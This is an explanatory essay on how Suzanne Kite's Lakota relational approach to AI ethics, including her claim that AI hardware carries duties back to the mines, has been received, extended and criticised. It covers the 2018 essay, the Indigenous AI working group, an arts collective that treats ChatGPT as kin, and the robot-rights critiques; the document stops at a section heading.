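# How Suzanne Kite's Indigenous relational approach to AI ethics has been received and criticised

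## What does Kite argue about our relations with machines?

Suzanne Kite, who often works as Kite, is an artist, composer and scholar from the Oglála Lakȟóta, an Indigenous people of the northern Great Plains. She directs the Wíhaŋble S'a Center for Indigenous AI at Bard College in New York State, and CCS Bard's *Suzanne Kite*, a faculty profile, lists her as an enrolled citizen of the Oglala Sioux Tribe with a doctorate from Concordia University. Her work on artificial intelligence draws on a wider body of Indigenous thought in which relations come first. They shape beings, knowledge and duties, and they belong to particular places. Kite includes computer hardware in these relations. She argues that a computer consists of stones and metals that people took out of the ground somewhere, and that nobody can make an AI ethically until they have made its physical parts ethically.

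Most of the argument appears in two texts. *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018) is an essay by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Kite. "How to Build Anything Ethically" (2020) is Kite's chapter in the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper*. She wrote the chapter in discussion with her cousin Corey Stover, her aunt Melita Stover Janis and Scott Benesiinaabandan.

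### The reply to Joi Ito

*Making Kin with the Machines* (2018) began as a competition entry. In November 2017, Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, published a manifesto called "Resisting Reduction" in the *Journal of Design and Science*, and the journal invited replies. More than 260 entrants responded, according to MIT News' *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future* (2018), and after a double-blind review the judges awarded ten prizes of $10,000. *Making Kin with the Machines* won one of them and later became the first chapter of Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues' *Against Reduction* (2021), an MIT Press book that collects seven of the winning essays.

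Ito wrote against the Singularity, the idea that AI will improve exponentially until it overtakes humanity. In the website version of his manifesto, *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, he proposed that we stop thinking of humans versus machines and speak of "extended intelligence", a system that includes both. Designers are part of such systems and cannot steer them from outside, so his motto was "Humility over Control". He measured success by flourishing, meaning vigour and health, rather than by scale or power.

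Lewis and colleagues shared Ito's dislike of the Singularity but thought he had stopped short, because he still puts human flourishing first. They cite as their clearest evidence a sentence in which he welcomes guidelines from the IEEE, an engineers' association, for developing AI around human wellbeing. This is weak evidence on its own, since the sentence contrasts human wellbeing with economic impact, and Ito ends by hoping that people can flourish "in harmony with Nature". The objection still holds, because Ito treats the ecosystem as a model of good regulation and never considers whether people might owe anything to a machine or to the rock it came from. In place of Ito's extended intelligence, Lewis and colleagues propose an extended "circle of relationships" that includes background programs, robot dogs and AI. They want humans to treat these with respect and reciprocity, "and not as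 mere tools, or worse, slaves to their creators".

### Who wrote what

The essay's introduction and conclusion are joint statements by all four authors. The three sections between them are in the first person and labelled "Author 2", "Author 3" and "Author 4", which in byline order are Arista, Pechawis and Kite. Journalists have confused Kite's claims with the joint ones. Albuquerque Journal's *Suzanne Kite's 'Dreaming with AI' at MoCNA invites play and reflection* (2025) credits Kite with a line from the joint introduction, and changes its "circle of relationships" to "circle of friendships". Rural Intelligence's *Lakota-Led AI Research Explores Ethics Through Indigenous Knowledge* (2026) credits all the authors with Kite's own argument about mines.

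Drawing on Hawaiian thought, Arista suggests treating AI as *ʻĀIna*, a play on *ʻāina*, the land that nourishes people. Arista's central story is about Hāloa, a stillborn child whose buried body became the taro plant, which then fed a younger brother of the same name and every generation after. Arista draws from such stories the idea of *pono*, a state of balance that people can judge only by the health of land and people together. Developers upset that balance when they imagine AI as a slave that adds to their own wealth and *mana* (power, life force).

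Pechawis writes as a Plains Cree person. The Cree language divides everything into animate and inanimate, but the division is flexible, and certain toys become animate while a child plays with them. Both animate and inanimate things have a place in *wahkohtowin*, the circle of kinship. When Pechawis asked the language keeper Keith Goulet about admitting AIs to this circle, Goulet immediately explained how to address them (*nisîmis* for a younger sibling) and said he would accept one "with a proviso". Most guests at a dinner party Pechawis hosted opposed the idea. Pechawis also proposes programming languages grounded in Cree understanding, and worries less about rogue machines than about AI in the service of governments and corporations.

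Kite put her name to a joint introduction that asks readers to conceive of computational creations as kin, but her own section never calls a machine a relative. Pechawis states outright that "these machines are our kin." Kite's claim about machines is narrower than that, although she makes a much broader claim about everything else.

### The Lakota section, step by step

Kite starts from ontology, an account of what exists and what kind of being each thing is. People live among objects they take to be neither intelligent nor alive, so they never consider having relations with them. Kite argues in the 2018 essay that people have to know a non-human is a being before they can behave ethically towards it. An ethics for AI therefore needs an ontology that establishes who can be a relation, and Lakota thought already includes non-human forms of being.

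Kite argues that Western thought treats humans and non-humans alike as resources to exploit. She takes the phrase "epistemology of control" from the philosopher Jim Cheney and ties it to colonization, capitalism and slavery. She also draws on the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who argued that any fool can treat a living thing like a machine and force it to perform, and that such force results in slavery. She concludes that no entity is safe under an ontology that "can enslave even a single object".

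This does not follow logically, since a society could draw a line between persons and things and keep to it. The claim is more persuasive as history. Once people accept a category of beings to whom they owe nothing, those with power can change who belongs in it. Kite does not spell this step out, but the joint conclusion comes close in recalling that scientists and preachers declared the authors' own peoples non-human. On this reading, refusing to treat objects as slaves also protects people.

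A relation requires more than recognition. Lakota people express how to act correctly towards others through protocol, a community's established way of doing things. Kite's example is the *huŋká*, a formal ceremony for making relatives. She quotes the ethnographer J. R. Walker, who recorded that it gives two persons a particular relationship and also relates them to others who have gone through it. Anyone who wishes to become *huŋká* should first consider whether they can provide the feasts, should give away all their possessions for the occasion, and should ask family and friends to give as well. The Lakota author Severt Young Bear Jr. adds that there is "a right and wrong way" to do it. Kite acknowledges that the ceremony makes human relatives. She herself extends it into a framework for "reciprocal relations with all beings", and she describes no *huŋká* with a non-human. The framework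 keeps the idea that entering a relation requires a person to give something up, and that they can do it wrongly.

Kite offers one possible answer to the question of who can enter such relations: "that which has interiority". She takes the term from the anthropologist Philippe Descola, who uses it for mind, soul or consciousness, including feelings, intentions and the ability to dream. In Lakota ontology, many kinds of things have interiority. Kite quotes the anthropologist David Posthumus, who lists animals, spirits, ghosts, rocks, trees, weather, medicine bundles, regalia and weapons. People make several of these, so being man-made does not by itself rule out a computer.

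Kite distinguishes making a thing from giving it a spirit. In the cosmology she describes, breath (*niyá*) and spirit (*šiču*) come from a powerful entity called Tákuškaŋškaŋ, and spirits come from the stars. Humans can see spirits, draw them out and even bribe them, but cannot create them. She contrasts this with science-fiction scenes in which a machine wakes up by its own will or a human inventor brings it to life like a god. If spirit always comes from outside, a machine cannot get one from its engineers or develop one by itself. Kite asks, but does not answer, whether machines already contain spirits that something else put there.

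The section takes its title from *wakȟáŋ*, which Kite understands as sacred or holy and glosses as "that which cannot be understood". She cites the Oglala holy man George Sword, for whom it was the basis of kinship among humans and between humans and non-humans. This is an unusual foundation for AI ethics, since authors usually want to know what a system is like inside before they decide how to treat it, and Kite's approach doesn't require that knowledge.

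Kite's argument about computers starts with stones. Her grandfather, Standing Cloud (Bill Stover), describes the stones in his hand as ancestors who see and know things and will talk through him to help people. AI is made of code and materials from the earth, so she argues that forming a relation with AI also means forming one "to the mines and the stones". Because extracting those materials involved exploitation, relations with AI are "relations with exploited resources", and an ethical approach has to reconsider every component, tracing it back to the mine.

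Kite combines two claims here, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first is a claim within Lakota ontology, that stones are ancestors with agency. The second is that a computer's user stands at the end of a chain of extraction and shares some responsibility for it, which can be supported with ordinary facts about supply chains alone. The second claim would support fair wages and cleaner mines, but only the first makes the stone itself a party to the exchange.

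### Interiority as a test, and its withdrawal

Near the end of the section, Kite writes that she is not arguing about which entities qualify as relations, or which are intelligent enough to deserve them. She says that when we turn to Lakota ontology, "these questions become irrelevant". Yet a page earlier she asked who can enter these relations and offered interiority as a possible answer, and she opened by demanding an ontology that defines who can be our relations.

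The most charitable reading starts from the words "could be". Interiority is an anthropologist's term, which Kite offers to outsiders as a translation of something Lakota people already take for granted. It describes what they find in the world and is not a test that a being must pass to be included. Such a test makes sense where beings are excluded by default. Where beings with an inner life are everywhere, the useful question is how to behave correctly towards a particular one, and the answer is to follow protocol. The 2020 chapter supports this reading. Kite writes there, "I am not asking that you think of the computer as 'sacred'", and asks readers to consider at what point they begin to respect things outside themselves.

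The questions become irrelevant only for somebody who has already adopted the ontology, and Kite gives other readers more reason to want its consequences than to think it true. People also need procedures for deciding what to do when the needs of two relations conflict, as those of a mining town and a river may, because seeing the world as full of relations doesn't settle such conflicts.

### From the sweat lodge to the computer

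In "How to Build Anything Ethically", Kite and her relatives compare the stages of building a sweat lodge with the stages of building a computing device to house an AI. A sweat lodge, where the Lakota purification ceremony takes place, is a small covered frame of willow poles. Inside, people pray and sing around heated stones that they call Grandmothers and Grandfathers. Building the lodge correctly means building it in a "Good Way", the Lakota expression for ethical protocol, which requires thinking seven generations ahead.

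| Stage | Sweat lodge | Computing device |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticing | Serve as Fire Keeper for someone else; wait for a vision before starting one's own practice | Study with knowledge keepers in computation, ethics and mining |
| Identifying need | The community needs purification, prayer and medicine | An AI program needs a physical home made in a Good Way |
| Identifying stakeholders | Stone spirits; plant, animal and human peoples; guardian spirits | The raw materials and their environment; communities at the mines and along transport routes; builders and users |
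| Identifying raw materials | Willows, rocks, cloth and buffalo hide, with an offering for what one takes | Fair wages, repair of the land, research into devices that need no mining |
| Constructing | A prayer at each crossing of the poles | Circuits with symbolic as well as practical design; tobacco at each step |
| Preparing internal components | Fire Keepers build the fire that heats the stones | Special care over the processor and memory, where the builder perceives the AI to be |
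| Waking up | Singers wake the spirits of the rocks | The programmer starts the code |
| Algorithm | Songs, with their language, poetry and order | Software, from training sets to interfaces |
| Transformation | Water becomes steam, willow becomes ash | Current becomes information that humans can perceive |
| Announcement | A feast honours the spirit | The makers name the computer and present it to its stakeholders |
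| Death cycle | The materials return to the earth or to use | Repair, reuse and recycling, for which the makers stay responsible |

The comparison is most useful when applied to raw materials. A person who cuts the sixteen willows must offer tobacco, or a piece of hair if they have none. Kite says that people model this giving on the animals, who give themselves to keep up old agreements with humans. She then asks what anyone offers the earth, or the people living on it, in return for minerals. Corey Stover says that people should not take what they cannot replace in a reasonable time, and should sometimes look elsewhere "instead of decimating an entire family of willows". Ore, unlike willow, does not grow back, which probably explains why the procedure goes beyond better mining and includes the goal of computers that use no mined material. Kite presents this goal as a matter for research,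 and she says plainly that some of her proposals are not yet possible.

Other rows are looser. One compares singers waking the spirits to a programmer launching a program, but the comparison gives no guidance on how to launch it. The entry on need is the weakest, because a lodge meets a community's existing need for prayer and medicine, while the device exists to house an AI and Kite does not say who needs the AI.

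That gap widens when Kite generalises to a complete AI, which she proposes requires eight "protocol streams", including data collection, hardware building, the coding language, compensation, and governance. Builders ask the same eleven questions about each stream. The questions follow the stages in the table, except that Kite gives compensation and continuing use their own questions, merges the waking up and algorithm stages into running the program, and drops the need stage. A team could therefore answer all eleven carefully without ever asking whether to build the AI. Kite has nevertheless continued to teach the questions. Course material from CUNY includes an exercise in which students write them down from a talk she gave at the University of Waterloo in November 2023 and then develop their own protocol stream.

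### Dreams, small systems and data

Kite has recently focused more on dreams and on the data that artists feed into machines. MIT List Visual Arts Center's *List Projects 31* (2025) describes dreams in her work as an ancestral technology and a research method. She translates them into a visual language that Lakȟóta women and two-spirit people have looked after, and musicians perform the resulting designs as scores.

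Kite uses small machine-learning systems. In one performance she moves a long synthetic braid fitted with sensors, and a program called the Wekinator learns from the sensor data and changes the sound as she moves. ArtReview's *Kite* (2025) reports that she calls the material she generates this way a "Lakȟóta dataset". WHEC's *How Indigenous engineers are using AI to preserve their culture* describes other works for which she recorded her dreams for three months and applied machine learning to the record. In these accounts, she does not say that models should always be small. But when a system learns from one person's movements or dreams, it is easy to say whose data it uses and on what terms, which the builders of a large commercial chatbot can hardly do, although this does not address where the metals in the hardware came from.

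ArtReview also reports that Kite insists AI is not a collaborator and regards it as a vessel, instrument or conduit. This can be reconciled with the joint essay's refusal to treat AIs as "mere tools", because the list of beings with interiority that Kite quoted in 2018 includes weapons and medicine bundles, so an instrument in that ontology can also be a being. But the emphasis has changed, since the joint essay looked ahead to strong AI as a possible new relation, whereas Kite now talks mostly about materials, data and the people who supply them.

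In March 2026, Kite told Rural Intelligence that she would rather develop new kinds of AI than critique the existing ones, and that Indigenous-led research often looks nothing like ChatGPT or Claude. She still considered reciprocity the most important Indigenous ethical value, and explained it as giving back more than one takes from the land, the deer and the trees. She also objected that people criticise Native communities for using new technology at all, then hold them to a higher ethical standard than anyone else when they do.

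The projects at Kite's Wíhaŋble S'a Center follow from this. The center lists Indigenous-based guidelines for AI among its aims, and its researchers use an EEG machine to test whether beadwork brings on a state like dreaming. Because this means collecting other people's brain and dream data, Kite wants to store it on sovereign Indigenous land under rules that elders set, following work by Māori researchers in New Zealand. Three business students are trying to calculate the environmental costs of AI and data storage, and have found it difficult. Kite presents all of this work as unfinished. On its page for her *Everything I Say Is True*, the annotated script of a 2017 performance, the Serpentine gallery quotes her as saying "There's no Indigenous AI that's been built yet". In 2026 she still described an ethical computer as something her field had only begun to work out.

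## Who has taken up the approach, and what have they used it for?

Most work that builds on the 2018 essay is by its authors and their collaborators. Others have mostly listed it, summarised it or set it for students, and few have argued with it. They tend to draw on the joint introduction, with its "circle of relationships", rather than Kite's section about stones and mines. One arts and research collective went much further and made ChatGPT a member.

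### Lists, a reprint and a summary

The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, lists the essay by Lewis and colleagues in an online library, with its opening lines and no comment. We Count, a project on AI and inclusion, also lists it, with a one-sentence description and tags such as "Bias", "Fairness" and "Trust". Lewis and colleagues objected that the conversation about AI considers only humans, and wrote that they were not trying to "diversify" it. The tags fit badly because fairer treatment of human users would not address that objection. A user of the forum MetaFilter shared the essay in April 2019 as *AI, Indigenous Epistemologies and the Circle of Relationships*, quoting the joint introduction.

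In 2021, MIT Press published the essay in a more academic setting, the collection by Arista and colleagues. Anonymous academics commented on drafts, and Kate Darling, who studies how people treat robots, wrote the introduction. The subtitle, *Designing a Human Future with Machines*, is an odd fit for a book whose opening chapter criticises Ito for putting humans first.

Muriam Fancy of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of Lewis and colleagues on 2 May 2021, and the institute reprinted it that summer in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). Fancy covers the Cree section in three paragraphs and Kite's in three sentences. Fancy quotes Kite's claim that people must know non-humans are beings before they can form relations with them, then writes that Lakota cosmologies provide an ethics and that Lakota protocols give priority to non-human interiority.

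Fancy leaves out everything physical in Kite's account, including the stones, the mines and the claim that relations with AI are relations with exploited resources. Fancy also omits the *huŋká* ceremony, so there is no example of how demanding it might be to follow a "protocol". Fancy keeps interiority but drops the passage in which Kite says that questions about who qualifies become irrelevant. A reader who knew only the summary would probably think she was proposing a test for inner life, which she says she is not doing.

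The summary softens the rest of the essay as well. Fancy says the authors build on Ito's "extended intelligence", though they called it "doggedly narrow", and does not mention that most of Pechawis's dinner guests opposed admitting AI to the circle of kinship. Fancy does urge people to read the original and offers to correct mistakes. But readers who stop at the summary will find a general case for including Indigenous knowledge in AI ethics, without Kite's demand that builders trace their components back to the mine.

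Some popular writing still discusses the materials AI is made from. thecultural.me's *Listening Beyond Human Frequencies* cites the joint essay and lists lithium, cobalt, copper, silicon and rare earths among the things a person takes on by becoming kin with AI. It also says the question is "not how to control AI, but how to relate to it". This goes further than Kite, who criticises an "epistemology of control" but includes governance and oversight in her 2020 plan for a complete AI.

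### From an essay to a research programme

The essay had more practical consequences among its own authors, who helped bring together the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group. The group held two workshops in Hawaiʻi in March and May 2019, which led to the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), a collection of fourteen contributions that includes Kite's chapter on building a computer. The working group names the 2018 essay as one starting point and a 2017 paper by Angie Abdilla and a co-author on Aboriginal knowledge and robotics as another.

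The workshops brought in many more peoples, including Māori, Coquille, Crow and Basque participants. In *Relation-Oriented AI*, Brown, Whaanga and Lewis (2023) count thirty-five participants, not all of them Indigenous, and name Kite as one of six organisers. They also set out the seven guidelines that the group agreed on; the 2018 essay had nothing similar. Under one guideline, an AI's place in the circle of relationships depends on each community and its protocols, so one community could address an AI as a younger sibling while another could refuse to accept it as family.

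Kite's concern with mines remains in the guideline on the "extended stack", which applies ethical design to every part of a system, from the extraction of its materials to their return to the earth. But the guideline's core ethic is "do-no-harm", and Kite asks for more. By the standard of her sweat-lodge comparison, somebody who cut willows without damaging the stand would still owe an offering. A company could satisfy the guideline by mining cleanly, but Kite would also ask what it had given back.

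In five days, an all-Indigenous team that included Arista also built a prototype of Hua Kiʻi, an app that recognises an object and supplies the Hawaiian word for it. The team soon had trouble with existing language software, which was designed around non-Indigenous ways of using language, and with the digital dictionaries it relied on, which were often flawed products of colonial history. Hua Kiʻi is a fair test of the kind of software Arista and Pechawis wanted, which starts from an Indigenous language and its keepers, but it does not test Kite's proposals for hardware.

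One member of that team, Michael Running Wolf, contributed a story about a future sovereign Hawaiʻi in which every visitor must use an AI guide called Kuanoʻo. The state penalises the use of languages other than Hawaiian in most public settings and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour. The story usefully counters the assumption that AI built on Indigenous values would be gentle with everyone.

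Data became a central subject, though the 2018 essay barely discusses it. In a July 2020 announcement of the position paper for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Krista Davidson quoted a researcher for whom data means "the sacred stories and voices of our ancestors". The researcher hoped people would come to respect Indigenous data sovereignty, a community's right to govern data about itself, as a basic human right.

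According to the working group's website, Indigenous AI, the workshops led to Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led research programme with Canadian government funding. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) set out the programme's founding argument in *Abundant intelligences* and trace their work to the 2018 essay and the workshops. They write that the AI industry has an epistemology problem rather than an ethics problem, because it works with too narrow an idea of intelligence.

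Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez mainly criticise a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in many environments. They object that this makes intelligence the property of a single agent and ignores the existing relations that every agent enters. They add that Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 public statement by Linda Gottfredson in which she also ranked racial groups by average IQ. This history is a good reason to examine the definition but does not show that it is wrong. The objection about relations is stronger, although Legg and Hutter could reply that other people and their customs are part of an agent's environment.

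The programme differs from Kite's project in needing a better theory of intelligence, because it aims to build systems. Kite's section does not depend on such a theory, since it treats relationships as independent of how intelligent a being is. The programme builds its systems through local groups called pods, of which there were four in 2024.

| Pod | Base | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee-Niitsitapi | Lethbridge and Western universities, Canada | Bringing stories, songs and poetry into how AI systems understand the world |
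| Ka Hawaiʻi Pae ʻĀina | University of Hawaiʻi West Oʻahu | Tools for farming decisions that combine soil science with Hawaiian knowledge |
| Aotearoa | Wellington and Palmerston North, New Zealand | Māori approaches to data on language, health and genealogy |
| Wíhaŋble S'a | Bard College, New York State | Lakota symbols, song-making and dreams in wearable and digital technology |

The Hawaiian pod takes its starting idea from Arista's section of the 2018 essay rather than Kite's. Arista suggested treating AI as *ʻĀIna*. The pod at Bard is based at Kite's own centre. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez describe AI tools there that "collaborate with a human dreamer", but ArtReview reported a year later that Kite insists AI is not a collaborator. The difference may be only one of wording, but wording matters in an approach that depends on naming relations correctly.

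The programme's procedure has six stages: understand, imagine, formalise, develop, implement and integrate. Formalising, in which researchers and knowledge holders identify the main concepts in a body of knowledge and encode them for a machine, is the hardest to reconcile with the 2018 essay, which says that Indigenous epistemologies do not treat abstraction as good in itself. Much of the knowledge exists in dances, songs and stories, and Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez concede that the gap between these forms and machine encoding may prove too wide to bridge. They also expect many communities to be wary of sharing what they know because of how researchers have used it before. They therefore plan agreements under which communities keep their rights and share executive decisions about how others use their knowledge.

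Mongabay (2026) reported in July that some Indigenous researchers have similar doubts about the whole field. They question whether a broad category of "Indigenous values" exists and whether anyone could translate Indigenous knowledge into AI tools. The first doubt applies less to Kite, who writes as a Lakota person about Lakota protocol, and both the 2018 essay and the position paper deny that a single Indigenous epistemology exists. The second applies directly to Abundant Intelligences, which has made translation one of its stages.

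Mining has nearly disappeared from this programme. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez list five technical areas for research: language, storytelling, environmental stewardship, systems of several interacting agents, and models of how culture shapes learning. None concerns making hardware. They cite researchers on the environmental harm AI causes, including some who would give up these systems altogether, but they choose to build because, they argue, staying out would leave the technology to existing elites. This is a reasonable argument about power, but it does not answer Kite's question about what a builder owes the place the metal came from.

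Coverage of the programme has emphasised other themes. In The Eastern Door, a newspaper in the Mohawk community of Kahnawake, Lewis talked about AI amplifying bias against women, minorities and Indigenous people. The New Real's *Beyond Human-Centered AI* mentions the 2020 position paper and repeats the programme's phrase about technology "optimised for abundance rather than scarcity".

### Digital humanities and decolonial computing

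In the digital humanities, which combine computing with subjects such as history and literature, Brown and colleagues make the fullest use of Kite's own work in their chapter in *Debates in the Digital Humanities 2023*. They cite the joint essay on kinship and on the danger of relating to machines as enslavers, and they cite Kite by name for the steps of building hardware in "A Good Way". Michelle Lee Brown and Hēmi Whaanga contributed to the position paper, and Lewis edited it, so this use of the approach also comes from inside the group.

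Brown and colleagues begin with materials, complaining that discussions of ethical AI disregard what systems are made from, how those materials were collected and which communities were involved. They write that silicon, plastic, aluminium and yttrium should affect how and when people engage with AI systems, disengage from them or "abstain" from them. The option to abstain adds to Kite's approach, because she assumes in her eleven questions that somebody will build the AI. But Brown and colleagues do not say what would justify abstaining, and their guidelines are about how to design a system.

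Research on decolonial computing, which studies how computing carries on colonial relations of power, often uses Kite's vocabulary but draws on different sources. In the thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Abeba Birhane defends a relational ethics that places justice, bias and fairness in their context and history, and that draws partly on *ubuntu*, a philosophy and way of life from sub-Saharan Africa. Birhane's argument parallels Kite's but has its own origins, so the word "relational" in a paper on AI is poor evidence that its author has followed Kite. The field has grown enough that Perera, Vidanaarachchi and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed it in *Indigenous peoples and artificial intelligence*.

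### ChatGPT as a member of the collective

Gesturing Towards Decolonial Futures (GTDF), an arts and research collective, has taken the title of the 2018 essay more literally than anyone else. Its co-founder Vanessa de Oliveira Andreotti is dean of education at the University of Victoria in Canada. The introduction to *Entangled ("whole shebang") Relationality in AI Kin-Machine Engagement*, Andreotti's published conversation with ChatGPT, credits the essay as the inspiration. The collective made the chatbot a member, called it a "kin-machine" and named it Aiden. It had earlier used the name Kai, which means food in Polynesian languages, but reconsidered over worries about cultural appropriation. To acknowledge the biases in the system's design, members imagine Aiden as a white, male, middle-class Stanford graduate who takes psychedelic drugs.

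In GTDF's *Yellow Silicon Circuit*, members say the chatbot then generated a suggestion that they bring it into their ceremonies. They agreed, and began each ceremony by telling it through the app what they were doing and asking whether it wanted to contribute. It once produced a prayer for technology.

GTDF's members draw on the joint 2018 essay, though they misname its lead author as "John Edward Lewis" and do not mention Kite. They take from it the duty to treat AI with respect and reciprocity, which they carry out mainly by talking to it. Kinship in the essay requires people to change how they make and use machines, whereas in GTDF's version they change how they address them. The first benefit that members report is insight into "how we relate to ourselves".

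Kite's text supports this practice only in part. GTDF asks what would happen if people saw an AI as bound up with the minerals, fossil fuels and workers that keep it running, which is close to Kite's view that a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines. The introduction to the conversation with Aiden also acknowledges a "high ecological cost". But neither text describes any offering or repair to the places harmed, and every further conversation adds to the harm. In the *huŋká* ceremony, by contrast, people consider what they can give before they begin.

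The idea of bringing an AI into ceremonies comes from Pechawis, who was thinking of a future, self-aware AI that had learned an Indigenous language, and who thought an invitation might depend on the AI and on the people hosting it. ChatGPT's readiness to take part does little to meet these conditions, because a chatbot trained to respond in the manner its users set up will readily write a prayer for people who have called it kin. Kite also does not treat fluent speech as the sign of a spirit, since the beings she describes at greatest length are stones, which speak through her grandfather.

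GTDF also replies to Sherry Turkle, a scholar of people's relationships with technology, who warns that agreeable machines may leave people less able to handle friction with one another. The members grant that her worry has some basis but say it rests on an assumption of human supremacy. That doesn't answer her worry, because even if a chatbot were kin, a relative who always agreed with you could still make you worse at handling disagreement.

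### Art and teaching

Art writers have retained more of Kite's argument about minerals than AI ethicists have. ArtReview begins its account of her work by quoting a talk in which she asks what computers are "but stones or rare minerals mined from the earth". An artist has the advantage of being able to exhibit the stones themselves. Kite's 2024 installation *Wičháȟpi Wóihanbleya (Dreamlike Star)* includes stones and a mirror alongside video and sound.

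The art world also tends to treat the essay as Kite's own. On its exhibition page *Terra Firma*, InterAccess says that the magazine *Canadian Art* featured "her article" under nearly the same title and put her sculpture *Ínyan Iyé* on its cover. Kite and Lewis also gave a keynote called "Making Kin with the Machines" at an event in Montreal, where other sessions covered subjects such as data surveillance and the authorship of algorithmic art. A writer for NYU ITP, a New York University programme in art and technology, found the keynote the most imaginative presentation there, "maybe even hopeful". This reception is warm, but the writers mostly describe Kite's work in her own terms without testing the argument behind it.

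University teachers use both the joint essay and Kite's later work. *Making Kin with Machines*, which the student Kormandy wrote for a course on Indigenous new media at the University of British Columbia, starts from a question in the joint introduction about how Indigenous people can reconcile bodily life on their own territory with virtual spaces that seem "generally disembodied". Kite's section offers an answer that the introduction does not, since virtual spaces that run on mined stone have a physical basis.

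The CUNY course unit relies on Kite's 2023 talk instead. In the unit, which takes 60 to 90 minutes, students consider what she thinks is necessary for making something in a "good way" and how she arrived at it. The same course material includes a tutorial for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. If students applied Kite's question about compensation to Midjourney, they would have to find out whose pictures were used to train it and what those people received in return.

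## Should machines be counted as kin at all?

Friends of one of the essay's authors were the first to object to making AI kin. Philosophers and legal scholars have since raised more systematic objections, mostly against writers on robot rights. These writers ask whether machines could have moral status, meaning that people would owe them duties for their own sake, or even legal rights. The objections apply to Kite only where she shares the views being criticised, and often she does not.

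### Doubts at the dinner table

Archer Pechawis raised the idea of accepting AIs into the circle of kinship at a dinner party in early 2018, where the guests were mostly Native and came from several nations. In the Cree section of the 2018 essay by Lewis and colleagues, he writes that most of the guests opposed the idea, some vehemently. In an email that May, one guest explained that AI had already been advanced as "exploitative, capitalist technology", which did not bode well for making it kin.

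Pechawis grants that these fears are well founded, but replies only that machines are kin in Cree understanding and that people should imagine the relationship with love instead of fear. This does not answer the guest's objection, which was about how companies make AI and what they use it for, because loving a product does not change how the company that sells it behaves. One dinner party is weak evidence of Indigenous opinion, but it does show that the authors' own Native friends do not all agree with the essay.

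Keith Goulet, the Cree language keeper whom Pechawis consulted by telephone, was more willing to accept an AI, but "with a proviso". He explained that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild, which suggests that people can count something as kin without treating it like a human relative. Goulet also expected many Cree people to refuse outright. Pechawis concludes that acceptance depends partly on how human, or how natural, an AI seems. This is hard to reconcile with Kite's section, where the most prominent non-human relatives are stones.

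Kite has a better answer to the guest than Pechawis does. She counts the mines as part of any relation with AI, so calling a computer kin adds to people's obligations and does not excuse the industry. She also makes her proposal conditional, with the words "If we are able to approach this relationship ethically". A reader could conclude that people cannot do so while the industry works as it does, and the guest's refusal would then follow from Kite's own premises.

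This answer works only if people accept those duties along with the name, and GTDF's adoption of ChatGPT shows that they may not. The guest sees AI as exploiting people, while Kite sees it as made from things that people have exploited. Both can be true, but a duty to the stones in a data centre does not help a worker whom the software monitors unless that worker also counts as a relation.

Tiara Roxanne is a Berlin-based scholar and artist of Purhépecha descent, according to transmediale's *Tiara Roxanne*. In *Digital territory, digital flesh* (2019), Roxanne argues that machine learning needs data sorted into categories, and that AI which sorts Indigenous communities by colonial categories reinforces the idea that Native people belong to the past. Roxanne calls this a trap of "recolonization". Roxanne is writing about AI in general rather than kinship, and also asks how Indigenous people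 might use AI tools to escape this categorisation.

Kite's datasets of her own movements and dreams partly achieve this. They help less with a commercial model that strangers trained on whatever others wrote about Lakota people, because calling that model kin would not change its categories.

### Human welfare before robot rights

Abeba Birhane's relational ethics does not extend to robots. In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) argue that robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights.

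Birhane and van Dijk argue that a human being is a living body that makes sense of the world through skills and social practices, and that tools become part of that activity. A blind person feels the street through the tip of a cane, but nobody thinks the cane feels anything. Birhane and van Dijk put robots in the same category as the cane, so they also reject the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson's proposal that robots should be slaves. In their view, a robot is not the kind of being that anyone can enslave.

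They also think the debate over robot rights does harm. In October 2019 a delivery robot blocked a curb ramp and trapped Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, in the road. They write that asking whether a ban would infringe the robot's rights is like "protecting the gun instead of the victim". In *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, an essay for general readers, they argue that robot rights would give technology companies more rights and less accountability. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, say the best legal comparison is corporate rights, which they blame for weakening the rights of workers, consumers and voters.

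Birhane and van Dijk direct their 2020 paper at Bryson, David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, and do not cite the 2018 essay. Their charge that robot rights could protect makers from accountability largely does not apply to Kite, who asks for no legal rights and describes duties that fall on the makers. Birhane and van Dijk also argue that it is hard to draw a boundary around the entity that would hold the rights, because supposedly autonomous systems depend on badly paid people who label images and prepare data. Kite likewise refuses to treat AI as self-contained, although she traces it back to the mining of its materials.

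Kite disagrees with Birhane and van Dijk about what machines are. She writes that non-humans are not inferior in status to humans, and she speaks of objects as things people can enslave. Birhane and van Dijk object to lists that put robots beside enslaved people and women, because they think such lists demean the people on them. They quote Coeckelbergh's sentence "We have emancipated slaves, women, and some animals" and read it as a white Western man's idea of who did the emancipating. Lewis and colleagues write as members of colonised peoples, which answers the complaint about who is speaking but doesn't show that anyone can wrong a machine.

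People can reject the language of slavery without deciding whether machines are kin. Birhane and van Dijk compare the owner of a robot "slave" to the participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who believed they were hurting a person who was really an actor. The actor suffered no injustice, yet some participants were traumatised by what they thought they had done. Treating robots as slaves could similarly damage people or their society even if the robots feel nothing. The joint conclusion to the 2018 essay contains a similar warning that this mindset debases even the supposed master.

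Pechawis is more open than Kite to the charge of distraction, because he wrote partly about future self-aware AIs. Birhane and van Dijk call it armchair philosophy to base arguments for robot rights on such futures. Their 2020 claim that the intelligent machine "remains a fantasy idea" has dated. But their main argument rests on what it is to have a living body, so more capable software does not refute it.

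### The case against putting humans first
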